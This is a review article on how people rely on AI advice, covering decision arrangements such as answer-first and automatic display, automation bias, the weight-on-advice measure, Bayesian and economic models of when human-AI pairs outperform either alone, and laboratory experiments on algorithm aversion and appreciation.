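# How people use AI advice: optional and compulsory use, automation bias, and which arrangements give the best decisions

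## Ways of putting a person and an AI together, and how reliance goes wrong

AI advice is a prediction, recommendation or draft that an algorithm produces for a person, who then makes a decision. For example, software may read a scan for a doctor, score a defendant's risk of reoffending for a judge, or estimate for a lender whether a borrower will repay. Someone has to decide whether the advice appears automatically or only on request, whether the person commits to an answer before seeing it, and who makes the final decision. The accuracy of that decision depends on these choices as well as on the software, because people can reject good advice and follow bad advice.

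Over-reliance means following AI advice that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting or discounting advice that is right. The tendency behind over-reliance is automation bias, in which people use automated output instead of looking for and weighing evidence themselves. The tendency behind under-reliance is algorithm aversion, a preference for human judgement over an algorithm that performs as well or better.

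An invented example shows how the arrangements differ. A radiologist checks chest scans for nodules, small growths that may be cancer, and the hospital has bought software that reads the same scans.

### The arrangements

The hospital could connect the two in at least eight ways, which run roughly from leaving everything to the radiologist to leaving nothing.

| Arrangement | What happens to a scan |
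|---|---|
| No AI | The radiologist reads it alone. |
| On-request advice | The radiologist reads it and may press a button to see the software's finding. |
| Answer-first | The radiologist records a finding, then sees the software's finding and may revise. |
| Automatic display | The software's marks are already on the scan when the radiologist opens it. |
| Alert only on disagreement | The radiologist records a finding, and the software's finding appears only if it differs. |
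| AI decides unless overruled | The software's finding goes into the patient's file unless the radiologist steps in. |
| Selective automation | The software settles some scans alone and sends the rest to the radiologist. |
| Full automation | The software settles every scan and no radiologist looks. |

Researchers use different names for the same arrangements. *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet* (2025), a review of 105 articles, calls automatic display "AI-first assistance" and answer-first "AI-follow assistance". Other researchers write of concurrent and sequential designs, or of one-step and two-step workflows. The reviewers identified 131 sequences of interaction in the articles, of which 67 used automatic display and 28 used answer-first. People had to seek the AI's help in 25, and the person or the AI could hand a decision to the other in only nine. There is therefore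 much more evidence about automatic display than about selective automation.

That review covered work up to June 2023. In *Defining and Categorising Human-AI Interactions in Clinical Trials*, Woolley, Collins and colleagues (2026) sorted 15 registered medical trials and found that in 13 the AI produced its output first and a human then decided. They chose the trials for variety, so 13 in 15 is not an estimate for medicine as a whole. Their categories also include a human "on the loop", who supervises an AI that acts, and a human "out of the loop", who does not supervise it. Human reviewers and language models classified the same records, and they agreed least about trials with a human on the loop and trials in which the AI came after the human. Registry entries often don't make clear whether the doctor saw the AI's advice before or after forming a view.

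Alerting people only when the software disagrees with them saves time, but it also makes the absence of an alert a sign of agreement. In *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024), participants made a yes-or-no decision and saw a machine-learning model's advice only if it contradicted them, so they learned that any advice they saw would be a disagreement. The researchers had first tried the task on ten students, none of whom changed an answer that the advice confirmed, and concluded that confirming advice was redundant. A radiologist in the same position would be falsely reassured by the absence of an alert when both the radiologist and the software had missed a nodule.

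### What "forced" can mean

Someone who complains that an employer forces AI on the staff may have any of three complaints, and the evidence on each is different.

Unasked display means that the advice appears whether or not the person wants it. A radiologist cannot help seeing the software's marks on the scan, but can ignore them. Compulsory use means that the person must use the tool. The radiologist has to run every scan through the software before signing the report, but may still write whatever seems right. Binding output means that the tool's output takes effect as it stands. The software's finding goes into the file, and the radiologist cannot change it.

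A hospital can have any one of these without the others. For example, it can display an AI's marks on every scan and have no rule about using them. A person can also freely choose to use an AI and then be bound by its output. The 2025 review describes experiments in which participants handed a decision to an AI without seeing its answer and could not supervise it afterwards. In one, they could pick stocks themselves or give part of their money to the AI to invest.

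AI use labelled "on request" is sometimes compulsory too. In 14 of the sequences in *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet*, participants asked the AI for its answer to the task itself, but asking was optional in only three of those and required in the other 11. Advice that is fully on request, meaning that a person can finish the task without consulting the AI, is therefore much rarer in experiments than one would expect from the count of 25.

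Telling people to use a tool is also very different from making its output binding. In *Delegating or Doing?* (2026), researchers instructed one group to rely on an AI assistant as much as possible. Some participants used it for many tasks, others rarely or never, and on average they used it only modestly more than a group with the same kind of access but no such instruction. The instructed group still made the fewest clicks and page changes of any group, since one successful request could replace a series of steps. So counting how often people consult an AI may understate how much of the work it does.

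### Following advice and overriding it

An override is a decision that departs from the AI's recommendation. Advice can be right or wrong, and a person can follow or override it, which gives four outcomes. In the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right in 75% of trials. Participants overrode right advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, for a total of 30.5%. By subtraction, they followed right advice in 54.2% of all trials and wrong advice in 15.3%.

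| | Person follows the advice | Person overrides the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice right (75%) | Correct reliance: 54.2% | Under-reliance: 20.8% |
| Advice wrong (25%) | Over-reliance: 15.3% | Correct override: 9.7% |

Participants responded correctly to the advice in 63.9% of trials. If they had always followed it, they would have been correct in 75%. They overrode about 39% of the wrong advice and about 28% of the right advice, so they had some sense of when the AI was wrong, but not much.

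The experiment also shows that people can score higher without getting better at judging an AI's advice. Some participants saw only the AI's overall recommendation, while others also saw separate advice for each type of input, explanations, or both. The share of correct responses rose from 61.8% with the plainest display to 66.9% with the fullest. Participants with the fuller displays were no better at telling good advice from bad. They scored higher because they followed the AI more often, and it was right three times in four. If the AI had been wrong more often than right, following it more often would have lowered their scores.

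The four-cell table also leaves out what the person thought before seeing the advice. If the radiologist had already spotted a nodule, a mark from the software on the same spot changes nothing, and "following" it is only agreement. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that about half used a stricter method, which concentrates on cases where the person's first answer and the advice differ and one of them is right. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes four possible outcomes. When the person starts out wrong and the AI is right, the person either switches (correct AI reliance) or keeps their answer (incorrect self-reliance). When the person starts out right and the AI is wrong, keeping their answer is correct self-reliance and switching is over-reliance. Researchers then report how often people switch when they should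 and, separately, how often they keep their answer when they should. Someone who always follows the AI scores perfectly on the first rate and zero on the second, so reporting both helps distinguish blind obedience from judgement.

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) also judges AI advice by whether it is better than, similar to or worse than the answer the person would have reached alone. Its example of under-reliance is a doctor who rejects an accurate AI diagnosis, and whose patient may die as a result. A hospital that looked only for doctors who follow AI advice too readily would miss that case.

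People who over-rely on AI can err by acting or by failing to act. A radiologist who orders a biopsy because the software marked a harmless scar as a tumour makes an error of commission, which *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* describes as "following incorrect advice". An error of omission is a failure to act because no prompt came, as when the software marks nothing, the radiologist stops looking, and a real tumour goes unreported. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers found both errors in aviation and monitoring tasks with automation that involved no AI.

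When an AI fails to flag a problem, the error is easy to overlook, since there may be no visible recommendation to follow or override. The person treats the lack of a warning as a sign that all is well. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, a 2019 paper, mentions reports that automation bias in medicine is strongest when the advice is that a case is normal. The paper distinguishes this bias from automation complacency, which is too little checking of an automated system that usually works. Clinicians are most prone to complacency when the system has been reliable, when they are doing several tasks at once, and when they are near the end of a shift.

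Measuring omissions requires a comparison group that works without the software, because a radiologist may miss a nodule with or without it. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, a 2017 experiment, had such a group. Participants whose software failed to raise an alert missed 28.7% more prescribing errors than participants without software. Overall, omissions were 13.5% more common than commissions, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of the three conditions, an easy task with interruptions.

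### How far a person moves towards the advice

Many judgements are numbers, and there a person can go part of the way. Say the radiologist estimates a nodule's volume at 100 cubic millimetres, the software's estimate is 140, and the radiologist settles on 110. The usual measure is the weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

In this example, the weight is (110 − 100) ÷ (140 − 100) = 0.25, so the radiologist moved a quarter of the way towards the advice. A weight of 0 means no movement, 1 means full adoption, and 0.5 means that the person averaged their first estimate and the advice. *GPT has become financially literate* (2023) credits the index to work by Harvey and Fischer in 1997. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) puts the usual movement towards another person's advice at 30 to 35% of the distance.

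The distance between a person's final answer and the advice doesn't show how much they relied on it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) points out that people can end up close to the advice for different reasons. Two radiologists might both write 138 when the software's figure is 140. If one began at 100 and the other began at 138 and never moved, the first radiologist's weight on the advice is 0.95 and the second's is 0.

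*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) notes that the formula behaves awkwardly in some cases. A radiologist who starts at 100, sees 140 and retreats to 90 has a weight of −0.25. One who starts at 138, sees 140 and ends at 144 has a weight of 3, which suggests heavy reliance even though the estimate changed by only six cubic millimetres. When the first estimate equals the advice, the formula divides by zero. Logg and colleagues followed common practice and reset values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. This limits the effect of extreme values on the average, but it treats someone who backs away from the advice as someone who ignored it.

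In one simple model, the weight also measures how much people trust the advice. If they combine the two estimates in proportion to how precise they believe each to be, a weight of *w* implies that they treat the advice as *w* ÷ (1 − *w*) times as precise as their own estimate. At a weight of 0.25, the radiologist treats the advice as one third as precise. We cannot tell from the weight whether the radiologist was right to do so. If the nodule's true volume is 145, the radiologist should have moved much further towards the advice, and if it is 95, any move towards it was a mistake.

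A larger limitation is that researchers can calculate the weight only if people give an estimate before they see the advice. The stricter counts of switching and holding firm also require a first answer. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people answered first. Automatic display is more common across the wider literature, so the most precise measurements of reliance come largely from a set-up that many users of AI advice never encounter. Answering first may also affect how much people rely on the advice. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) cites earlier findings that people over-rely less on wrong recommendations when they have to answer first.

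### Two yardsticks for the result

Measures of reliance describe what people do with advice. They don't show whether the arrangement is worth having, which depends on what it is compared with. Suppose a radiologist alone is right on 80 scans in 100, the software alone on 90, and the radiologist using the software on 86. Together they get six more scans right than the radiologist alone, but four fewer than the software alone.

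Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, call it "human augmentation" when the combination beats the person alone, and "human-AI synergy" when it beats both the person alone and the AI alone. They pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, the combinations outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*), but did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.23. Both results can hold because, when the AI performs better than the person, its advice can improve the person's decisions a lot and still leave the pair below the AI, since the person overrides some advice that was right.

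Economists and computer scientists have other words for these outcomes. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) uses "impairment" for assistance that makes the person perform worse, and "automation" for cases where the AI should replace the person. "Complementarity" means that the person and the AI do better together than either does alone.

The right standard depends on what else the hospital could do. Vaccaro and colleagues accept the easier one, beating the person alone, where legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out full automation. If the law requires a doctor's signature on every report, the software's 90 isn't available, and 86 is an improvement on 80. If the hospital is free to let the software read some scans alone, involving the radiologist in those scans means four fewer correct readings in every hundred. Many studies test only for augmentation, and unless they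 also measure the AI alone, readers can't tell from the results whether the person should be in the decision at all.

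## What theory says a person should do with AI advice

In principle, advice never has to make a decision worse, because a person can ignore it. Someone who combined the AI's information with their own by the rules of probability would do at least as well as the AI or the person alone. Economists and computer scientists start from this ideal person, called a Bayesian decision-maker. They then ask which departures from the ideal would make a person with advice decide worse than the AI alone, or even worse than the same person without advice.

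### Combining two probabilities

Suppose a radiologist is assessing a nodule of a kind that turns out to be cancer half the time. Going by the patient's history and symptoms, the radiologist puts the chance of cancer at 75%, or odds of 3 to 1. The software, which has only the scan, puts it at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. Because the starting odds are even, the radiologist should multiply the two odds if the estimates rest on independent evidence. The result is odds of 3 to 4, or a probability of about 43%.

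Researchers usually work with the logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, because evidence then adds up:

log-odds of the answer = log-odds from own evidence + log-odds from the AI = 1.10 − 1.39 = −0.29

A log-odds of 0 is a probability of 50%, and −0.29 is again about 43%. "Independent" here means that once you know whether a patient has cancer, the history doesn't help predict what the scan will look like.

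When the starting odds are not even, both estimates already include them, so the person has to subtract them once when combining the estimates. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* gives an example in which a disease affects one patient in 1,000, and the doctor and the AI each flag 70% of the sick and 1% of the healthy. One flag multiplies the odds of disease by 70, which raises the probability from 0.1% to only 6.5%. Two independent flags multiply the odds by 70 twice, which raises it to 83.1%. The two flags together justify treating the patient, though either alone would not. Averaging the two estimates would have left the doctor at 6.5%. The weight on advice can't describe the right response here, since the advice equals the doctor's first estimate.

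People seldom give the two sources equal weight. A simple model of this multiplies each source's log-odds by a weight before adding them, and ideally both weights are 1. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that radiologists reading chest X-rays put a weight of 0.26 on the AI and 0.88 on their own evidence. With those weights, the radiologist in the example reaches log-odds of 0.88 × 1.10 − 0.26 × 1.39 = 0.61, or a probability of about 65%.

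Whether the gap between 43% and 65% matters depends on how bad each of the two possible errors is. If a needless biopsy is as bad as a missed cancer, the radiologist should order a biopsy whenever the chance of cancer is above 50%, so 43% and 65% lead to opposite decisions. If a missed cancer is four times as bad, the cut-off falls to 20%, and the radiologist should order the biopsy either way.

Giving the AI too little weight wastes information but on its own does no harm. Agarwal and colleagues prove that a person who makes only this mistake adjusts in the right direction but not far enough, so if the advice changes their decision, the new decision is the one an ideal decision-maker would make. Giving the AI too much weight is more dangerous. A radiologist who is 90% sure of cancer and sees a software estimate of 20% should end at 69%. A radiologist who gives the software's log-odds double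 weight ends at 36% and abandons a diagnosis that the combined evidence still supports.

### When a person with advice beats the AI

A simpler way to test the pair is to count right and wrong answers. Suppose the radiologist and the software each answer yes or no on 100 scans, with the radiologist going first.

| | Software right | Software wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist right | 62 | 8 |
| Radiologist wrong | 23 | 7 |

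Of 100 scans, the radiologist alone gets 70 right and the software alone gets 85. They agree on 69, so the result depends on what the radiologist does with the other 31. If the radiologist switches to the software's answer in half of the 23 cases where only the software is right, and in a quarter of the eight where only the radiologist is right, that gains 11.5 correct answers and loses 2. The final score is 79.5, which is 9.5 higher than the radiologist's score alone but 5.5 lower than the software's.

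Write *s* for the rate of switching when the software is right and *t* for the rate when it is wrong. Then:

score = 70 + 23*s* − 8*t*

To pass 85, the radiologist needs *s* to be greater than (15 + 8*t*) ÷ 23.

| Share of own right answers given up (*t*) | Share of own wrong answers the radiologist must give up (*s*) |
|---|---|
| 0% | more than 65% |
| 25% | more than 74% |
| 50% | more than 83% |
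| 75% | more than 91% |
| 100% | impossible: the score is at most 85 |

A radiologist who never follows wrong advice, but follows right advice only half the time, scores 81.5. One who switches to the software's answer equally often whether it is right or wrong can at best match the software, by always switching. Beating the software therefore requires some ability to tell right advice from wrong.

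Beating one's own unaided score is far easier, because *s* only has to be a little more than a third of *t*. A radiologist who switches in a quarter of the cases where the software is right and half of those where it is wrong judges the advice very badly, but still improves from 70 to 71.75. This is consistent with Vaccaro and colleagues' finding that people with AI did better on average than people alone.

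If the radiologist chose correctly in every disagreement, the score would be 93. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (2022) treats a rule that always picks the party with the lower expected error as the ideal, but says it is probably not a realistic model of how people use advice. Even that rule can't correct the seven scans that both the radiologist and the AI get wrong. *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes gains from picking the better answer in each case from gains from reaching a joint decision that is better than either party's own. The rare disease example shows the second kind of gain, because two estimates that each pointed to no treatment combined into a strong case for it.

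The arithmetic also shows why the most accurate AI may not be the best adviser. Suppose different software is right on only 82 scans, but its errors overlap less with the radiologist's. It alone is right on 28 scans, the radiologist alone is right on 16, and both are wrong on only two. If the radiologist still switches to the AI's answer in half the cases where the AI alone is right, and in a quarter of those where the radiologist alone is right, the radiologist now scores 80 instead of 79.5. Perfect choices would yield 98. However, the radiologist has to resolve 44 disagreements instead of 31. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, argue that developers have neglected this extra work, and that an AI should give advice only where the expected gain is worth the expert's time. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (2025) reaches a related result for people who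 hand over whole cases. The AI that performs best alone is not always the best one to delegate to, because the person will use it only for some of the cases.

### Counting the same evidence twice

The log-odds rule assumes that the estimates rest on independent evidence, which isn't the case when a radiologist and a program read the same scan. If both estimate a 75% chance of cancer because of the same shadow, there is only one piece of evidence and the chance is still 75%. Taking the agreement as confirmation is a mistake called correlation neglect, and it leads the radiologist to multiply the two odds of 3 to 1 and arrive at 9 to 1, or 90%.

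*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* works out what it costs. In its model, the person and the AI are estimating a number, and each draws on part of a common pool of clues. The overlap, *λ*, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. The person knows how reliable the AI is but treats its estimate as wholly new information. If *p*, *h* and *a* are the precision of the starting knowledge, of the person's clues and of the AI's clues, and *T* is their sum, the person's expected squared error is:

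1 ÷ *T* + 2*λa* ÷ *T*²

The first term is the error the person would have if the clues really were separate, and the second is the penalty for overlap. When less than half of the AI's clues are old news, access to the AI always helps, however weak it is. Above one half, a weak AI makes the person worse, and it starts to help only when *a* exceeds (*p* + *h*)(2*λ* − 1). Setting *p* and *h* to 1 gives these results:

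| Overlap | Person alone is best | Person with AI is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | never | AI precision below 1.55 | above 1.55 |
| 0.67 | AI precision below 0.68 | 0.68 to 1.10 | above 1.10 |
| 0.85 | AI precision below 1 | never | above 1 |

When overlap is high, the employer should have the person decide without the AI until the AI is the better of the two, and then let the AI decide alone. In the model, if the AI keeps improving and people keep ignoring the overlap, full automation eventually becomes the best arrangement at any overlap above zero. It would never outperform an ideal decision-maker, who could always learn something from the person's own clues. The paper therefore recommends training AI to predict what people miss, and training people to notice when advice repeats what they know.

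A person who ignores overlap can even update in the wrong direction. Suppose a shadow of a certain kind usually leads the software to report an 80% chance of cancer, and this time it reports 60%. Taken alone, 60% is mild evidence for cancer. But a radiologist who has already seen the shadow should take it as a sign that something else in the scan was reassuring, and become less worried. Agarwal and colleagues show that advice can hurt only when the person updates upwards and should have updated downwards, or the reverse.

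### When better advice reduces effort

So far the person's own evidence has been fixed. In practice people have to work for it, and they may work less when an AI is likely to find the answer anyway, an effect called effort crowd-out. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models this with an employer, an employee and an AI. The AI identifies the employer's best option with probability *E*, at no extra cost. The employee chooses how much effort, *e*, to put in, and the burden of that effort falls on them. *e* is also the probability that they find out what the options are worth.

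Take the simplest case, in which both want exactly the same outcome, the value of success is 1 and the cost of effort is *e*² ÷ 2. Without an AI, the employee chooses full effort and always succeeds. With an AI, the employee's effort makes a difference only when the AI fails, so they choose *e* = 1 − *E*. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is:

*E* + (1 − *E*)²

An AI that works half the time (*E* = 0.5) halves the person's effort and lowers the chance of success from 100% to 75%. With a worse AI that works 20% of the time (*E* = 0.2), the chance of success is higher, at 84%. At *E* = 0.9 it is still only 91%, and the employer breaks even only if the AI is perfect.

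These numbers are extreme because the example assumes a relation between effort and accuracy that makes employees infallible when they try, and few are. If effort responds only weakly to the AI's quality, the employer always prefers the better AI. But the example shows that people can fully share their employer's aims, understand the AI perfectly, and still do worse with a more reliable one. An experiment with recruiters has since measured this kind of drop in effort.

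Athey and colleagues conclude that an employer who needs the employee's effort might choose an AI that is less reliable than technology allows. If the employee has the final say, the employer might even prefer an "antagonistic" AI, biased towards options the employee dislikes, so that the employee works harder to avoid relying on it. Giving the AI the final say reduces effort further when the employee's aims differ from the employer's, because the employee's work then affects the decision only when the AI finds no answer.

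### When advice changes who gets the blame

A judge who releases a defendant against the software's recommendation, and turns out to be wrong, may face questions that a judge who followed it would not. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model a person who suffers an extra loss from errors made against the advice. When the software recommends jail, the judge releases the defendant only if the risk of reoffending or failing to appear is no higher than:

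cost of a needless detention ÷ (cost of a needless detention + cost of a bad release + extra blame)

If the two errors are equally bad and there is no extra blame, the cut-off is 50%. If the blame is as bad as either error, the cut-off falls to 33%. A judge who puts a defendant's risk at 40% after considering everything, including the recommendation, should then release the defendant but instead jails them.

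McLaughlin and Spiess show that loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than equal gains, has the same effect even without formal sanctions. A judge who compares each outcome with the result of following the software, and feels losses twice as strongly as gains, acts exactly as if the extra blame equalled the harm from the error.

The damage can be calculated in one of their examples. The judge and the software each see a different number, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and the defendant should go to jail if the two add up to 1 or more. The software recommends jail when its number is above one half. If the two kinds of error are equally bad, a judge without advice is wrong in 25% of cases, and a judge who uses the advice ideally is wrong in 12.5%. If wrongly releasing someone against the advice also brings blame that is as bad for the judge as the error itself, the error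 rate rises to 13.2%. If the judge fears blame so much that they never release against the advice, the rate is 18.75%. That is still better than no advice, because the software's number is as informative as the judge's. If the software knew much less than the judge, strong enough blame would make the advice worse than none.

This also means that an AI built to make decisions should be changed before it is used to give advice. Under the model, the software should recommend jail less often if judges are afraid to overrule that recommendation. It should also be able to give a neutral "don't know" when it is unsure. Provided that a "don't know" carries no blame, McLaughlin and Spiess prove that some rule of this kind always does at least as well as both the person alone and the AI alone. Replacing the recommendation with a risk score doesn't remove the problem, because a judge may treat a high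 score as a recommendation to jail. In that case, withholding middling scores can help, even though it gives the judge less information.

### Who should have the last word

The best argument for letting people overrule an AI is that they have information it lacks. A radiologist may have spoken to the patient, and a house valuer may have seen a photograph that the software never received. Hemmer and colleagues distinguish this from differences in skill, where the person and the AI have the same information but process it differently. In the example of 100 scans, making the AI's output binding would lead to the wrong answer on the eight that only the radiologist read correctly.

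Private information helps only if people use it selectively. Suppose a shop manager's software predicts sales of 100 umbrellas and the manager expects 140. If the manager has no particular reason for the higher figure, the difference is probably noise and the software's forecast is the better one to use. If the manager knows about a coming festival that isn't in the software's data, 140 is better. A manager who always splits the difference predicts 120, which is too high in the first case and too low in the second. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* hypothesises that people behave like this, giving the algorithm a constant weight whether or not they have information it lacks. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) summarises research showing that people rely on algorithms too much when their own insight is more valuable, and too little when it isn't.

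The algorithm can also use the manager's knowledge without the manager making the final decision. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proposes asking people how far the algorithm should adjust its forecast for information it doesn't use. The manager would answer "not at all" on an ordinary day and "up by 40" before the festival, and the algorithm would produce the final forecast. The paper proves, for simple models, that this is more accurate than asking for the person's own forecast, because people's forecasts contain random error. So private information is a stronger reason to consult people than to let them decide. However, in the model of Athey and colleagues, the right to decide motivates people to find things out.

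Conflicting aims weaken the case for discretion. A hiring manager may want to discriminate, and a lorry driver may prefer a route through a friend's town at lunchtime. Athey and colleagues give both examples and measure the conflict by *α*, the value to the employer of the employee's favourite option as a share of the best option's value. If *E* is at least as large as *α*, the AI should have the final say no matter how hard the employee would otherwise work. An AI that finds the best option 70% of the time should therefore overrule an employee whose favourite is worth 60% as much to the employer as the best option. Asking such an employee for adjustments doesn't solve the problem, since they can exaggerate. Agarwal and colleagues note that people may report strategically, but leave this to future work.

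When judges and the software's designers want the same thing, judges' fear of being blamed for overruling the software only causes useful information to be lost. McLaughlin and Spiess note that when their aims differ, for example because judges are much harsher or more lenient than the designers intend, the same fear can improve decisions by the designers' standard. That improvement has little value if the designers' standard is wrong. Athey and colleagues assume in their model that the AI's choices serve the employer, although they acknowledge that it is hard to write an employer's aims into software.

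### What the models take for granted

The log-odds rule works only if the AI's probabilities and the person's own estimates are both calibrated, so that one in five of the cases rated at 20% turns out to be cancer. The person also has to know how their errors correlate with the AI's. Working this out requires a record of cases that both have judged, not just an accuracy score for each, and most people who receive AI advice have never seen such a record.

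Each model also studies one weakness and leaves out the others. The person who double-counts evidence in the *Bayesian Framework* is neither lazy nor afraid of blame, and knows exactly how precise the AI is. They also never learn from experience, which matters for the conclusion that automation must eventually be the better choice. In the model of Athey and colleagues, everyone knows the AI's reliability, and neither the employee nor the AI can lie about what an option is worth. The 100-scan calculation assumes fixed switching rates, but a radiologist who notices the software failing may start to switch less.

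Theory can't determine how much a person's information overlaps with the AI's, how much blame the person faces, or how much the AI's advice changes their effort. Behaviour alone often doesn't reveal which of these affected a decision. A radiologist who drops a correct diagnosis after seeing the software's answer may have given that answer too much weight, double-counted evidence that the software had also used, examined the scan carelessly, or feared an inquiry. The remedies differ, and some conflict. Making the software more accurate helps the radiologist who trusts it too much, but may lead the one who examines scans carelessly to put in even less effort.

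## Laboratory experiments on whether people take advice from algorithms

Research on whether people accept advice from algorithms grew out of the finding that simple formulas often predict better than experts. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies that compared experts who weighed the facts in their heads ("clinical" prediction) with formulas that combined the facts by a fixed rule ("statistical" prediction). The outcomes included academic performance and parole violations, and the formulas were more accurate. In 2000, Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found that formulas were on average 10% more accurate than people.

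Experts often ignored the formulas. When Vrieze and Grove surveyed 183 clinical psychologists in 2009, only 31% used them to make clinical predictions. A survey like this can't show whether the others distrusted formulas, had none to hand, or thought their own judgement was better. Logg and colleagues point out that for decades the evidence of distrust consisted of anecdotes, such as clinicians' hostile reception of Meehl's findings.

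### Losing confidence in an algorithm after seeing it err

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments, with 2,367 participants in total, on when people reject a better forecaster. In three, participants used application data to predict how well MBA students had done. In the other two, they predicted how US states ranked by number of departing airline passengers. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same data.

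Four of the experiments randomly assigned participants to see the model's forecasts, a person's forecasts, both or neither. Those who saw forecasts also saw the correct answer after each of 10 or 15 practice cases. Everyone then had to choose whether the model's forecasts or a person's would determine their bonus. In most of the experiments, that person was the participant. Participants made one choice for all the forecasts that counted.

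Every group would have done better to bet on the model. People's average errors were 15 to 29% larger than the model's in the MBA task and 90 to 97% larger in the airline task. Yet participants who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it in all four experiments. Across the five experiments, 741 participants saw both the model and a person perform. The model did better for 610 of them (83%), but they were still among the least likely to bet on it.

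Seeing the model's forecasts sometimes had only a modest effect. In the largest experiment, among participants who thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect forecast, 63% of those who had not seen its forecasts bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had. In a smaller version of the same experiment, participants who saw the model win were not significantly less likely to choose it than those who hadn't seen it perform, but the repeat with 1,036 participants found a significant difference.

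Participants forgave human errors more easily than the model's. In the first experiment, those who had seen no forecasts rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 out of 5, while those who had seen both the model's forecasts and their own rated it at 2.63. Confidence in themselves barely differed between the two groups, at 2.70 and 2.66. Among people who were equally confident in both, most bet on the human.

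Participants were right to lose some confidence in the model. In the largest experiment, those with no experience of the task expected the model to get 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got six. Those who had seen both sets of forecasts expected about 16. They were more realistic about the model, but they also overestimated themselves, expecting to get nearly nine states right when people got about two.

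### Letting people adjust the forecast

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested whether people would use an imperfect model if they could change its forecasts. Participants predicted high-school students' percentile ranks on a maths test. The researchers told everyone that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Most participants then chose between their own forecasts and the model's, under different rules about changing the model's forecasts.

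| What users of the model could do | Chose the model: laboratory | Chose the model: online |
|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 32% | 47% |
| Adjust each forecast by up to 2 percentiles | not tested | 68% |
| Adjust each forecast by up to 5 percentiles | not tested | 71% |
| Adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles | 76% | 71% |
| Overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% | not tested |

People found a little control nearly as attractive as a lot, and they didn't use all the control they had. Those allowed to adjust the forecasts by up to 10 percentiles changed them by five on average, and those allowed up to two changed them by 1.3.

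Participants who could adjust the model's forecasts were more accurate than those who couldn't, because more of them used the model. But their adjustments often made the forecasts worse. A third experiment, with 818 participants, separated these effects by assigning people a method for the first ten forecasts. Half had to use the model's forecasts unchanged. The others could adjust them, either by up to 10 percentiles or as much as they liked. Participants who couldn't adjust the forecasts made smaller errors than those who could adjust freely, and did about as well as those limited to 10 percentiles. They were also less satisfied than both other groups.

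Everyone then learned how inaccurate their forecasts had been and chose a method for ten more. In every group, more than 80% chose to use the model in some way, so most people were still willing to use it after seeing errors when they had the option to adjust its forecasts. Average errors on the new forecasts were 17.9 percentiles for people who made limited adjustments, 18.2 for those who used the model unchanged, 20.3 for those who adjusted freely and 24.5 for those who relied on themselves. Because people chose their own method, these gaps could partly reflect differences between the people who chose each one. However, the researchers controlled which kind of adjustment each person could choose, and people offered limited adjustment forecast more accurately than people offered unlimited adjustment.

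People want control over forecasts from other people as well as from algorithms. In a further experiment, letting participants adjust the forecasts by up to five percentiles raised the share who chose an algorithm's forecasts from 46% to 69%, and the share who chose another participant's forecasts from 21% to 41%. Some apparent distrust of algorithms may therefore be reluctance to be bound by any judgement other than one's own.

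### Preferring advice that comes from an algorithm

Logg and colleagues instead tested whether people give advice less weight because an algorithm produced it. In their main experiments, which were answer-first, everyone saw the same advice, but some were told that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from one or more people. Both descriptions were usually true, because the algorithm averaged people's estimates.

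| Task | Weight on advice, "algorithm" label | Weight on advice, "human" label |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing a person's weight from a photograph (online) | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| The same task (students) | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Forecasting the chart positions of songs | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Predicting how someone would rate a possible date | 0.38 | 0.26 |

In the photograph task, the advice was 163 pounds and the true weight was 164. Given how much online participants relied on the advice on average, someone who first guessed 183 would end at 174 if told the advice came from an algorithm and at 177 if told it came from people. The algorithm label therefore made people more accurate. Older participants relied on the algorithm as much as younger ones did, and participants who were better with numbers relied on it more.

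The results surprised specialists. Logg and colleagues showed the dating task to 119 researchers, recruited mainly through a mailing list for the study of judgement and decision-making, and offered a prize for accurate predictions. On average, the researchers predicted that participants would give more weight to advice from people than to advice from an algorithm.

Even people who favour an algorithm can rely on it too little. In another version of the photograph task, participants read either that the advice came from one randomly chosen person or that an algorithm had based it on the estimates of 314 people. Participants gave the person's advice a weight of 0.24, when the best weight would have been about 0.5. They gave the algorithm's advice 0.34, but Logg and colleagues put the ideal weight at 1, because an average of 314 guesses is so much better than a single guess. Participants therefore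 fell further short of the ideal weight with the algorithm than with the person.

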